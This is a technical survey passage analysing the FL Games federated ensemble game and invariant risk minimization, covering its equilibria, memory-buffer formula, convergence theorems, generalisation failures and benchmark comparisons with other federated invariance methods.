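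This effect is too weak to explain the published test scores on its own. In the linear version of Colored MNIST, even the bounded equilibrium follows colour whenever colour and shape conflict. The stopping point matters more in the experiments, because every run ended in a low-accuracy phase of an oscillation. A linear ensemble trained with FedSGD at a small learning rate would approach the pooled solution smoothly, without such a phase.

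### The memory formula

According to the text of FL Games, a client with buffers responds to "a uniform distribution over the past strategies of its opponents". The printed formula, however, adds each opponent's buffered average to its current predictor, so every opponent counts twice. If w̃_q is the average of client q's buffer, client k's best response satisfies

w_k + Σ_{q≠k} w_q + Σ_{q≠k} w̃_q = w*_k.

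If play comes to rest, each buffer contains only copies of the current predictor. The condition is then w_k + 2(S − w_k) = w*_k, and adding it up over all the clients gives

S = (Σ_k w*_k)/(2m − 1).

When clients share an optimum, this is two thirds of the optimum for two clients, three fifths for three, and ten nineteenths for ten. Each client responds as if its opponents contributed twice as much as they do, so every client contributes too little.

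Test accuracy would not reveal the problem. Multiplying all the scores by two thirds leaves the highest score highest, so the predicted classes stay the same and only the confidence changes. A prediction that should have 90% confidence would have 81% with two clients and 76% with ten.

When the clients disagree, the original unbounded game has no equilibrium, but the formula gives the modified game a resting point. With optima of 1 and 3, client 1 plays 5/3, client 2 plays −1/3, and the ensemble is 4/3, which is two thirds of the mean optimum. This doesn't make the predictor any more invariant. In the linear version of Colored MNIST, the resting point has a weight of 0.19 on shape and 0.40 on colour, so test accuracy would still be 10%.

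The clients do not always reach the equilibrium either. When two clients share an optimum and have one feature with the same variance for both, small gradient steps bring the ensemble to two thirds of the optimum, but any difference between the clients' weights grows exponentially. If the variances differ, this growth eventually makes the ensemble diverge too. Exact simultaneous responses do not converge even when both clients start from the same weights. With buffers of five, the error changes sign and grows by about 16% each round.

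The text describes a version of fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1949. In ordinary fictitious play, each player responds to the average of all its opponents' choices so far, rather than to their current choices. If this process converges, it converges to an equilibrium of the original game, so the shrinkage disappears.

Fictitious play also ends the two-client cycle. With a shared optimum of 1 and a start at zero, the ensemble moves to 2 in the first round, then to 1 in the second, and stays there. With m clients, the ensemble reaches a shared optimum in round m, but it can move far away first. With ten clients and the same start and optimum, it is 126 away from the optimum in rounds four and five.

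A finite buffer works if it is long enough for the number of clients. Suppose each of m clients responds exactly to the average of its opponents' last b predictors. On a feature with a shared optimum, the ensemble then converges if m ≤ b, cycles if m = b + 1, and diverges if m > b + 1. If clients responded exactly, buffers of five would be enough for five clients but not for the ten in the largest experiments by Gupta and colleagues.

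In the bounded game, memory delays the cautious equilibrium that was the reason for bounding the weights. The weights have to drift apart until one of them reaches its limit, and memory slows this drift. Buffers of five reduce its speed to a third, while a full memory slows it more and more as the history grows. With a full memory, optima of 1 and 3, and B = 4, client 2 reaches its limit in round 11 instead of round 3. With optima of 1 and 1.2, it would take hundreds of trillions of rounds. Until then, the ensemble stays at the mean of the two optima, as if there were no bounds.

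### Proofs for federated games since 2023

Researchers have proved convergence for other federated games, including games with several local steps, noisy gradients and clients that only sometimes take part. Most of these proofs require a condition that the ensemble game does not satisfy.

In PEARL-SGD, as Yoon and colleagues call their algorithm, each client takes τ gradient steps between exchanges. Besides the main condition, F(x)ᵀ(x − x*) ≥ μ‖x − x*‖², which the ensemble game fails, each player's loss must be convex and smooth in its own choice, the gradient noise must have bounded variance, and for some ℓ > 0

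F(x)ᵀ(x − x*) ≥ ‖F(x)‖²/ℓ for every x.

The ratio κ = ℓ/μ measures how hard the game is. If L is the largest smoothness constant of any player, the learning rate may be at most

1/(ℓτ + 2(τ − 1)L√κ).

With exact gradients, the squared distance to the equilibrium then shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. Extra local steps do not save rounds in this case, because the permitted learning rate falls roughly as 1/τ. When gradients are noisy, extra local steps do reduce communication. After T local steps in total, the expected squared error is of order 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, and the clients have communicated only about √T times.

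If the learning rate is too high for the number of local steps, each player moves to its best response to the other players' outdated choices. Yoon and colleagues call this "player drift" and note that it can make play diverge. In their test on a two-player quadratic game, more local steps at a fixed learning rate first improved the result, then worsened it, and finally caused divergence. The ten clients in the example above fail in the same way.

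The ensemble game meets the theorem's conditions only when the clients have the same covariance matrix, the same optimum and the same starting weights. The clients then always move together, so the cancelling moves that break the main condition never occur. The theorem's limit on the learning rate keeps each client's move below 1/m of the way to its best response. In this case, though, pooled training would also find the shared optimum.

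An L2 penalty λ‖w_k‖² on each client's weights would also make the game satisfy the main condition, with μ = 2λ if the clients share a covariance matrix. But the equilibrium would then be the solution of pooled training with an L2 penalty, as the analysis of the first experiments showed. Bounding the clients' choices doesn't bring the game within the theorem. PEARL-SGD has no step that keeps choices within limits, and the theorem requires every player's gradient to be zero at equilibrium, whereas a client at its limit usually has a non-zero gradient.

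Zindari, Yazdkhasti and colleagues (2025) independently analysed the same kind of local update in *Decoupled SGDA for Games with Intermittent Strategy Communication*. They found that it can save communication even with exact gradients if the game is weakly coupled, meaning that the players' interaction is small compared with the part of each player's objective that depends on its own choice. Their measure of coupling, L_c, bounds how much players' gradients can change when opponents' choices are out of date.

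In the ensemble game, by contrast, a client's gradient depends only on the sum of the weights, so an opponent's move affects it exactly as much as the client's own. For a single feature with the same variance at every client, L_c is m − 1 times the curvature of a client's own risk, and exact simultaneous responses also multiply the error by m − 1. Zindari and colleagues also assume strong monotonicity, which the ensemble game never satisfies.

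*Compressed Per-Player Local Methods for Multiplayer Federated Learning* (Balani, Yoon and Loizou, November 2026) addresses message size, which is also a problem in FL Games. Under the same assumptions about the game as before, it shows that players can compress what they send and still converge exactly, provided that they send the changes in their choices and their gradients are free of noise. Compressing the choices themselves can prevent convergence, because the compression error is proportional to the size of the message, and near an equilibrium the changes become small while the choices don't. A variant called PEARL-SVRG removes the effect of gradient noise, but it needs one full pass through each player's data per round.

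Compression would work less well in an unbounded ensemble game with clients that disagree. Even after the ensemble stops moving, the clients keep making nonzero changes that cancel each other out, and independent compression errors would keep them from cancelling exactly.

Partial participation also appears in work on a different question, how much each client chooses to contribute. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026) lets clients decide how many of their examples to use, and *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* (Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault, 2026) lets them choose the number of training batches. The second paper builds on a 2023 theorem by Murhekar and colleagues, who proved that best-response dynamics in such a game converge to an approximate equilibrium. In Meghrazi and colleagues' version, the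 server picks p of the m clients at random in each round, and each selected client takes one gradient step, staying within its permitted range.

They assume that the matrix of second derivatives of the players' utilities is negative definite by a margin of at least λ and that its entries are at most L in size. The expected squared distance to the equilibrium then shrinks by at least the factor

1 − (p/m) · λ²/(m²L²)

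per round. This guarantee is weak for large groups. With 30 clients, of whom three move per round, it takes about 6,200 rounds to halve the squared distance even in the best case, λ = L. The ensemble game does not meet the assumption at all, because no utility changes when two clients make opposite moves.

Two other results do cover part of the bounded ensemble game. *Efficient Gradient Methods for Distributed Saddle Problems* (2026) gives a method for games that are merely monotone, in which opposite moves may leave the gradients unchanged. Each agent controls its own variable and can have its own limits. The bounded game with linear predictors, squared error and a shared covariance matrix has this form, since for any two combinations of weights x and x′ with ensembles S and S′

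(F(x) − F(x′))ᵀ(x − x′) = 2(S − S′)ᵀΣ(S − S′) ≥ 0.

If the covariances differ, the left side can be negative.

The other result concerns best responses themselves. Liu, Wang and Zuazua, in *Nonlinear equilibrium transitions in a potential game model for federated learning* (2026), study clients that choose how much local training to do. The server pays client i a reward that grows with everyone's effort, and the client bears a quadratic cost:

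payoff = (r/m) · s_i · Σ_j s_j − c_i s_i²

Here s_i is the client's effort, c_i its cost coefficient and r the reward factor that the server sets. The game has a potential and, for all but one value of r, a single equilibrium. In an example with two clients, each with c_i = 1 and an effort between 1 and 5, both choose 1 if r is below 4/3 and 5 if it is above. At r = 4/3, the potential has a flat direction and there are infinitely many equilibria. The ensemble game also has flat directions when the clients share both a covariance matrix and an optimum, because opposite changes to their weights leave the potential unchanged. If they share the covariance matrix but have different optima, some opposite changes raise or lower the potential.

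Liu and colleagues prove a general theorem about games in which players take turns making exact best responses. The game must have a potential, and each player's set of choices must be closed, bounded and convex. Payoffs must be strongly concave in each player's own choice, and their gradients must change at a limited rate. Each move again raises the potential by at least an amount proportional to the move's squared length, so at least one of the first K rounds must contain only small moves. In that round, each player's opponents barely move after the player chooses its best response, so at the end of the round no player can gain more than an amount of order 1/K by changing its choice.

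The bounded game with a shared covariance matrix meets all these conditions. The potential function had already shown that turn-taking converges there, and this theorem adds a rate. If c is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, then at the end of at least one of the first K rounds, no client can lower its risk by more than

m c² (P_start − P_min)/K.

For two clients with optima of 1 and 3, a variance of 1 and B = 4, the bound is 34/K. This is very loose, since play stops changing in the third round. The theorem doesn't cover simultaneous play, where the same clients can cycle forever if they agree. It also doesn't cover the neural networks in FL Games, whose risks are not convex in their weights.

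## Do invariant equilibria generalise? Evidence from 2020 to 2026

An equilibrium of the unrestricted ensemble game is an invariant predictor, so it is optimal for every training client. Theorem 1 does not cover clients that join later. Whether the predictor works for them depends on how many different environments the training clients held and on what the representation can do with their data.

### A spurious combination that looks stable

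In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied IRM in a simple classification model. The label y is 1 or −1, and every feature is normally distributed around a mean proportional to y. The means and variances of the invariant features are the same at every client, while those of the spurious features vary from client to client.

The following example fits this model but is not from the paper. Both labels are equally common, and all the noise has variance 1. An invariant feature C has mean 0.5y at every client. Two spurious features, A and B, have means y and 0 at client 1, and these means are swapped at client 2. Each spurious feature therefore relates to the label differently at the two clients. But the sum A + B has mean y and variance 2 at both clients, so it predicts the label equally well at both. Now suppose a new client joins, where A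 and B both have mean −y.

| Representation keeps | Best rule: predict the sign of | Accuracy at clients 1 and 2 | Accuracy at the new client |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | 69% | 69% |
| A + B | A + B | 76% | 8% |
| C and A + B | C + A + B | 81% | 19% |

All three rules are invariant across clients 1 and 2. The outer objective selects the third rule because it has the lowest risk, and by Theorem 1 that rule is also an equilibrium ensemble. Better convergence would not help, because the two clients' data look exactly the same when viewed only through C and A + B, so training provides no evidence that A + B is unreliable.

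In the linear version of the model, having more training environments (E) than spurious features (d) avoids this, barring coincidences. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that every nonzero linear invariant predictor then ignores the spurious features. If E ≤ d and the clients' spurious means are linearly independent, some invariant predictor uses spurious features and has a lower risk than the best predictor without them. The example has E = d = 2, and training with a third client like the new one would have shown that the sum was unreliable.

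This requirement is weaker than that of Arjovsky and colleagues. With ten features, five of them invariant, it requires six environments instead of eight. But the result is also the first proof that this many environments are necessary, and d can be very large in images. Colored MNIST has one spurious feature, so its two training clients already meet the condition. The standard benchmarks for the game therefore do not test this weakness.

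The bounded game can sometimes reach the ideal rule with fewer environments. If the two clients fit linear regressions to C, A and B, the game has an equilibrium at that rule, with a weight of 0.4 on C and zero on A and B. Client 2 has no use for A, so it cancels any weight client 1 gives A, and client 1 likewise cancels any weight client 2 gives B. However, this result depends on how the features are encoded. If the inputs were C, A + B and A − B, the clients would agree about the sum, and an equilibrium would give it the same weight as C.

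### Many clients, few environments

The condition is on the number of environments, and a federation can have far more clients than environments. If a hundred hospitals use two types of scanner and are otherwise alike, they supply two environments. Another client with the same distribution as an existing one adds data but does not rule out any more spurious combinations.

Slight differences between clients matter in theory but provide little evidence. Suppose a third client joins the example during training, and both A and B have mean 0.55y there. In a logistic model, that client's best coefficient on the sum is 1.1 instead of 1, so the sum is no longer exactly invariant. But using a coefficient of 1 would barely increase the client's loss, and a modest sample would not be enough to distinguish the two coefficients.

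In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained text classifiers with the IRMv1 penalty on two environments. They varied the gap between the environments in how often a misleading cue agreed with the label. With no gap, IRM cannot detect the cue and is equivalent to pooled training. A small gap was often enough for the penalty to start working, and accuracy when the cue was reversed tended to rise as the gap widened.

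Similar clients cause a further problem in the bounded game, where the equilibrium follows the median of the client optima. A large group of near-identical clients will contain the median, so the few clients whose data could expose a spurious feature have little effect on the equilibrium.

### Flexible representations

Rosenfeld and colleagues also constructed a failure case for non-linear representations. Their representation passes on only the invariant features when an example's spurious features lie close to those of some training client, and passes on everything otherwise. The predictor on top is the one pooled training would find. The combined model therefore behaves almost exactly like the ideal rule on the training data, but like a model from pooled training on a sufficiently different client.

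With 100 spurious features, one version of this predictor departs from the ideal rule on at most about four training examples in a million, so its IRM penalty is tiny. In the game, clients with linear predictors on this representation could gain almost nothing by changing them, so play that stops once the gains are negligible could stop at this predictor. But if the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough at the new client, its error rate there can exceed 97%.

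Kamath and colleagues reply that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise them. They cite 2021 work by Ahuja, Wang and others, who argue that IRM has an advantage over pooled training only if the environments overlap substantially. This answers the objection by limiting the claim to overlapping environments, which excludes clients whose equipment leaves its own mark on every image.

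The other reply changes the method. Ahuja and other colleagues added a penalty on the variance of the representation's output to IRMv1, so that the representation keeps as little information as possible. According to Yoshida and Naganuma's summary of the theory, this "information bottleneck" makes the representation discard the spurious features for certain models of how the data arise. The method would not identify the stable feature in the example with A and B, though, because the extra penalty depends only on the spread of the predictions, and C and A + B look equally stable in training.

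### When invariance does not carry over

Kamath and colleagues found a different failure, which adding environments does not fix. They used the two-feature version of Colored MNIST, but shape now agreed with the label 90% of the time, and colour agreed with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. By symmetry, a predictor needs only two numbers, u and v. Its output in the direction of the shape is u when shape and colour agree and v when they conflict. The truly invariant choice is u = v = 0.8.

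The IRMv1 penalty only checks whether rescaling the prediction would reduce the risk. If β is the rate at which colour disagrees with the label, the penalty is zero when

u²(0.9 − 0.8β) + v²(0.1 + 0.8β) = u(0.9 − β) + v(β − 0.1).

Both sides are linear in β, so if they are equal at two values of β, they are equal at all of them. Adding more environments to any two therefore doesn't rule out any more solutions. The four solutions are (0, 0), (0.8, 0.8), (0.96, 0.29) and (0.29, 0.96). Linear IRM chooses (0.96, 0.29) because it has the lowest training risk. The table gives half the mean squared error.

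| Predictor | Colour right 80% | Colour right 75% | Colour right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Truly invariant | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Linear IRM does worse at the distant client than pooled training. All three predictors assign the same labels, so they are equally accurate and differ only in confidence. But when Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on this version of Colored MNIST, the penalty and pooled training gave about the same test loss.

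The game has an advantage here because the failure comes from restricting the final predictor to linear functions. At (0.96, 0.29), a client with a flexible predictor could lower its risk by adjusting the two outputs separately, so this pair is not an equilibrium. Clients that use linear predictors on a learned representation lose this advantage.

Full IRM also has problems, and the game shares them. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, two features are both invariant in every environment. The rule based on the first always has a loss of 0.47. The rule based on the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments from −1/6 to 1/3. If θ is negative at all the training clients, the outer objective selects the second rule, although its loss can approach 0.50 elsewhere. Both rules are equilibrium ensembles, and nothing in training favours the safer one.

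They also asked when invariance on the training environments extends to a whole family of environments. Almost any two environments suffice if inputs and labels take finitely many values and the data distribution is an analytic function of some parameters (roughly, if its behaviour on any small region determines it everywhere). It is not enough for the environments to vary continuously, since in one such construction even infinitely many training environments do not determine how the rest behave.

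This is consistent with the condition E > d because a finite set of inputs allows only finitely many groupings, and two randomly chosen environments are unlikely to agree on a misleading one by accident. With continuous features, one can tune a combination to the clients at hand, as with A + B. For infinite input spaces, the guarantee by Kamath and colleagues requires a whole region of training environments.

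Finite samples add another difficulty. Kamath and colleagues changed the correlations in three environments by at most 0.005, about as much as sampling error might, after which the only predictor that satisfied exact linear IRM was the one that always outputs zero. The unbounded game loses its equilibrium for the same reason. Ahuja, Wang and others responded by allowing a small tolerance in the invariance condition, and they bounded the number of samples this version needs.

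### Tests of the game by other researchers

The broadest comparison, by Zhang and colleagues, covers seven IRM methods on seven datasets. Kush Varshney co-wrote both this paper and the 2020 game paper. The datasets include Colored MNIST and its relatives, CelebA (photos of faces, where hair colour is a misleading cue for smiling), and VLCS and PACS, whose environments are image sources or styles such as cartoons and sketches. The scores below are average accuracies in per cent, over 19 test environments for the first three datasets and four for the others. BLOC-IRM is the method Zhang and colleagues propose.

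| Dataset | Pooled training | Penalty IRM | Game | BLOC-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored Object | 41.1 | 64.4 | 62.9 | 66.0 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 40.4 | 61.5 | 60.4 | 63.7 |
| CelebA | 72.4 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| VLCS | 63.2 | 62.7 | 62.3 | 63.6 |
| PACS | 70.0 | 68.9 | 68.1 | 70.3 |

The game gained about 20 points where the experimenters planted a strong misleading cue. On CelebA, VLCS and PACS it did slightly worse than pooled training, and the loss of 1.8 points on PACS is well outside the variation between runs. Its advantage on Colored MNIST also depends on the test. In the usual test environment, where colour is wrong 90% of the time, the game beat both the penalty and the newer method Fishr, but when colour was wrong less than 40% of the time it came last of the three. We would expect this pattern from ensembles that predict the opposite of the label that colour indicated in training.

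BLOC-IRM builds on the game but drops the separate players. Each environment takes a gradient step on its own copy of the predictor, and the method averages the copies into one. It trains the representation with a penalty on each environment's gradient at that average, which brings back the penalty weight that the game was meant to avoid.

Yoshida and Naganuma measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Their main score is the average gap between the two across groups of predictions with similar confidence. An invariant predictor should be equally calibrated in every environment. On Colored MNIST, both the game and pooled training were often overconfident in the test environment, and the game's results varied widely between settings. Yoshida and Naganuma suspect that this happens because each client's classifier overfits its own data. The oscillations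 could also contribute, since confidence would depend on where a run stopped.

They also compared the methods on rotated digits, PACS and VLCS, stopping each run at a threshold on validation accuracy. The game's test accuracies were 87.8%, 72.7% and 69.5%, each within about a point of pooled training. The variance of its calibration error between environments averaged 9.2, compared with 13.4 for pooled training and 31.1 for penalty IRM. They describe the information-bottleneck method as the most consistent, but its average variance was 9.4, so it is practically tied with the game, and three seeds per method are too few to separate them.

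### The game in language models

The most informative experiment is in *Invariant Language Modeling* (Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues, 2021). It continued training two small language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, which predict missing words. The body of each model served as the representation, and each environment had its own output layer, or head. All the heads predicted together, but each environment's batch updated only its own head and the shared body.

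One environment contained clean Wikipedia articles, and the other contained full web pages with their HTML code. The test used clean text that the models had not been trained on. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the text, so lower is better.

| Training | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 4.71 | 3.93 |
| One head per environment, used separately | 4.65 | 3.74 |
| Ensemble, every batch updates every head | 4.66 | 3.79 |
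| Game | 4.43 | 3.66 |

The third row is valuable because it has the same architecture as the game, without the separate players. Peyrard and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to competition between the heads, but some of it could come from slower learning in the heads. With n linear heads and plain gradient steps, the two methods would differ only in that each batch moves the game's ensemble of heads 1/n as far, though the real heads and optimiser are more complicated. Clean Wikipedia was one of the training environments, so this test shows resistance to noise from another client rather than success with a new one.

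A second experiment used two environments that differed only in how they used gendered words. The game reduced gender bias more than pooled training as long as the modified environment was less than about 80% of the size of the unmodified one. Above that, the two methods were indistinguishable. Equal turns would produce this pattern, because they give a small environment as much influence as a large one. Pooled training with more weight on the small environment might achieve the same, and would be a useful baseline for federations where a few hospitals hold most of the data.

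Dhurandhar and colleagues also tested their explanation method, which adds a limit on the total size of the weights to the bounded game. One measure of whether explanations of nearby examples agree about a feature's direction is 1 if each feature has the same sign in every explanation and 0 if the signs are evenly split. They report that the method's explanations are much more stable than those of LIME, the standard tool, and about as faithful to the model. Two of the researchers had worked on the original game, and the environments are artificial, so the results are evidence that the bounded game's solutions are cautious, not that they succeed with new clients.

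### Federated invariance without players

FL Games is one of several ways to look for invariance in a federation. Gupta and colleagues mention two others from 2021, by Francis and colleagues and by Tenison and colleagues, but swap their descriptions. Francis and colleagues kept the IRM penalty, while Tenison and colleagues used gradient masking, in which the server reduces or blocks changes to a weight if the clients' updates would move it in different directions.

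In the strictest form of masking, a weight changes only if all the clients' gradients have the same sign. With two clients and a single uncorrelated feature, small steps from a weight of zero lead to the equilibrium of the bounded game. If the client optima are 1 and 3, both gradients increase the weight until it reaches 1, where it stops. If the optima are −1 and 3, the weight stays at zero. With more clients, masking can stop closer to zero than the game does, because it stops at the first disagreement. Optima of 1, 3 and 4 give a weight of 1 under masking, but the game gives the median, 3.

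However, the result depends on the starting point. A weight that starts at 2, between optima of 1 and 3, stays at 2. Gupta and colleagues list such "dead zones" among the known failures of masking, along with sensitivity to small perturbations.

FedIIR, a 2023 method by Guo and colleagues, instead aligns the clients' gradients. A simple version penalises the squared distance between each client's gradient and the average gradient. If linear clients have the same feature covariances, the penalty has no effect, because the difference between their gradients is the same for every predictor. If the covariances differ, the penalty can help, but equal gradients need not be zero, so the gradients can match at a predictor that is optimal for neither client.

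A fourth option is to minimise the IRMv1 objective with standard FedSGD. The objective is a sum of terms that each involve one client's data, so each client can compute the gradient of its own risk and penalty and send it to the server. Because the server needs only the sum of these gradients, secure aggregation can hide the individual ones.

The table below compares the four on the linear version of Colored MNIST. The weights are new calculations, except those in the first row, which are the pooled solution that simultaneous play reproduces. The alignment penalty has a coefficient of 100, and the IRM penalty is very strong.

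| Method | Each client receives | Weights on shape and colour | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game with plain gradient steps | every other client's predictor | 0.29, 0.60 | 10% |
| Strict gradient masking | the shared model | 0.30, 0.51 | 10% |
| Gradient alignment | the shared model and average gradient | 1.23, 0.14 | 75% |
| Penalty IRM | the shared model | 0.50, 0 | 75% |

Masking ends within rounding error of the bounded game's equilibrium, which also relies on colour. Alignment removes most of the weight on colour but makes the weight on shape more than twice as large as it should be. Only the penalty produces the invariant predictor, and it would fail in the example where shape predicts correctly 90% of the time.

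There is less evidence on neural networks. Gupta and colleagues compared FL Games with only one other method that seeks invariance, the earlier turn-taking game, so we can't tell from their scores whether FL Games is better than masking, alignment or a federated penalty.

### What has followed since 2025

The newest evidence favours the penalty, at least for text. Grunenwald and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the 768 numbers that a frozen DistilBERT produces for each text. They paired each of three datasets (book reviews, news articles and film plots) with three ways a misleading cue can arise. The label may produce the cue, a hidden variable may influence both, or the selection of examples may link them. Each combination had two training environments and a test environment in which the cue was reversed.

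Penalty IRM beat pooled training in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On book reviews with a cue produced by the label, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 67.2%. However, penalty IRM reduced accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data.

A less artificial test used short biographies, where gender is a cue for profession. In training, gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. With the association reversed, pooled training averaged 43.4% accuracy over ten pairs of professions, while IRM averaged 78.8%. IRM's accuracy also depended on the penalty weight. When Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews as a cue for the reviewer's opinion, a weight of 10 raised accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. A weight of 100 made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but lowered accuracy to 70.4%.

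This set-up would suit a federation, since a client with a two-class task would send only 768 numbers per round. It is also where the game is weakest, because with a frozen encoder and linear predictors, simultaneous play with plain gradient steps follows the same path as pooled training. On the book reviews, it would presumably have ended near 11.7%. Bounded weights might do better, but nobody has published an experiment that tests them in this set-up.

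The result is limited because Grunenwald and colleagues inserted most of the cues themselves and knew how the environments differed. They cite earlier work in which IRM had no consistent advantage across naturally occurring shifts and helped little when the environments were different genres of text. They leave fully trained language models to future work.

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) proposes creating environments by asking a language model the same question in several contexts, such as different personas, disciplines or languages. The model would then extract what the answers have in common, and could also be trained on the result. The paper argues that IRM struggled partly because a label carries only a few bits and reveals little about how a classifier reached it, whereas a language model's answer can describe the mechanism itself. Whoever asks the question would choose the contexts,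 and no client would have to supply data or a predictor.
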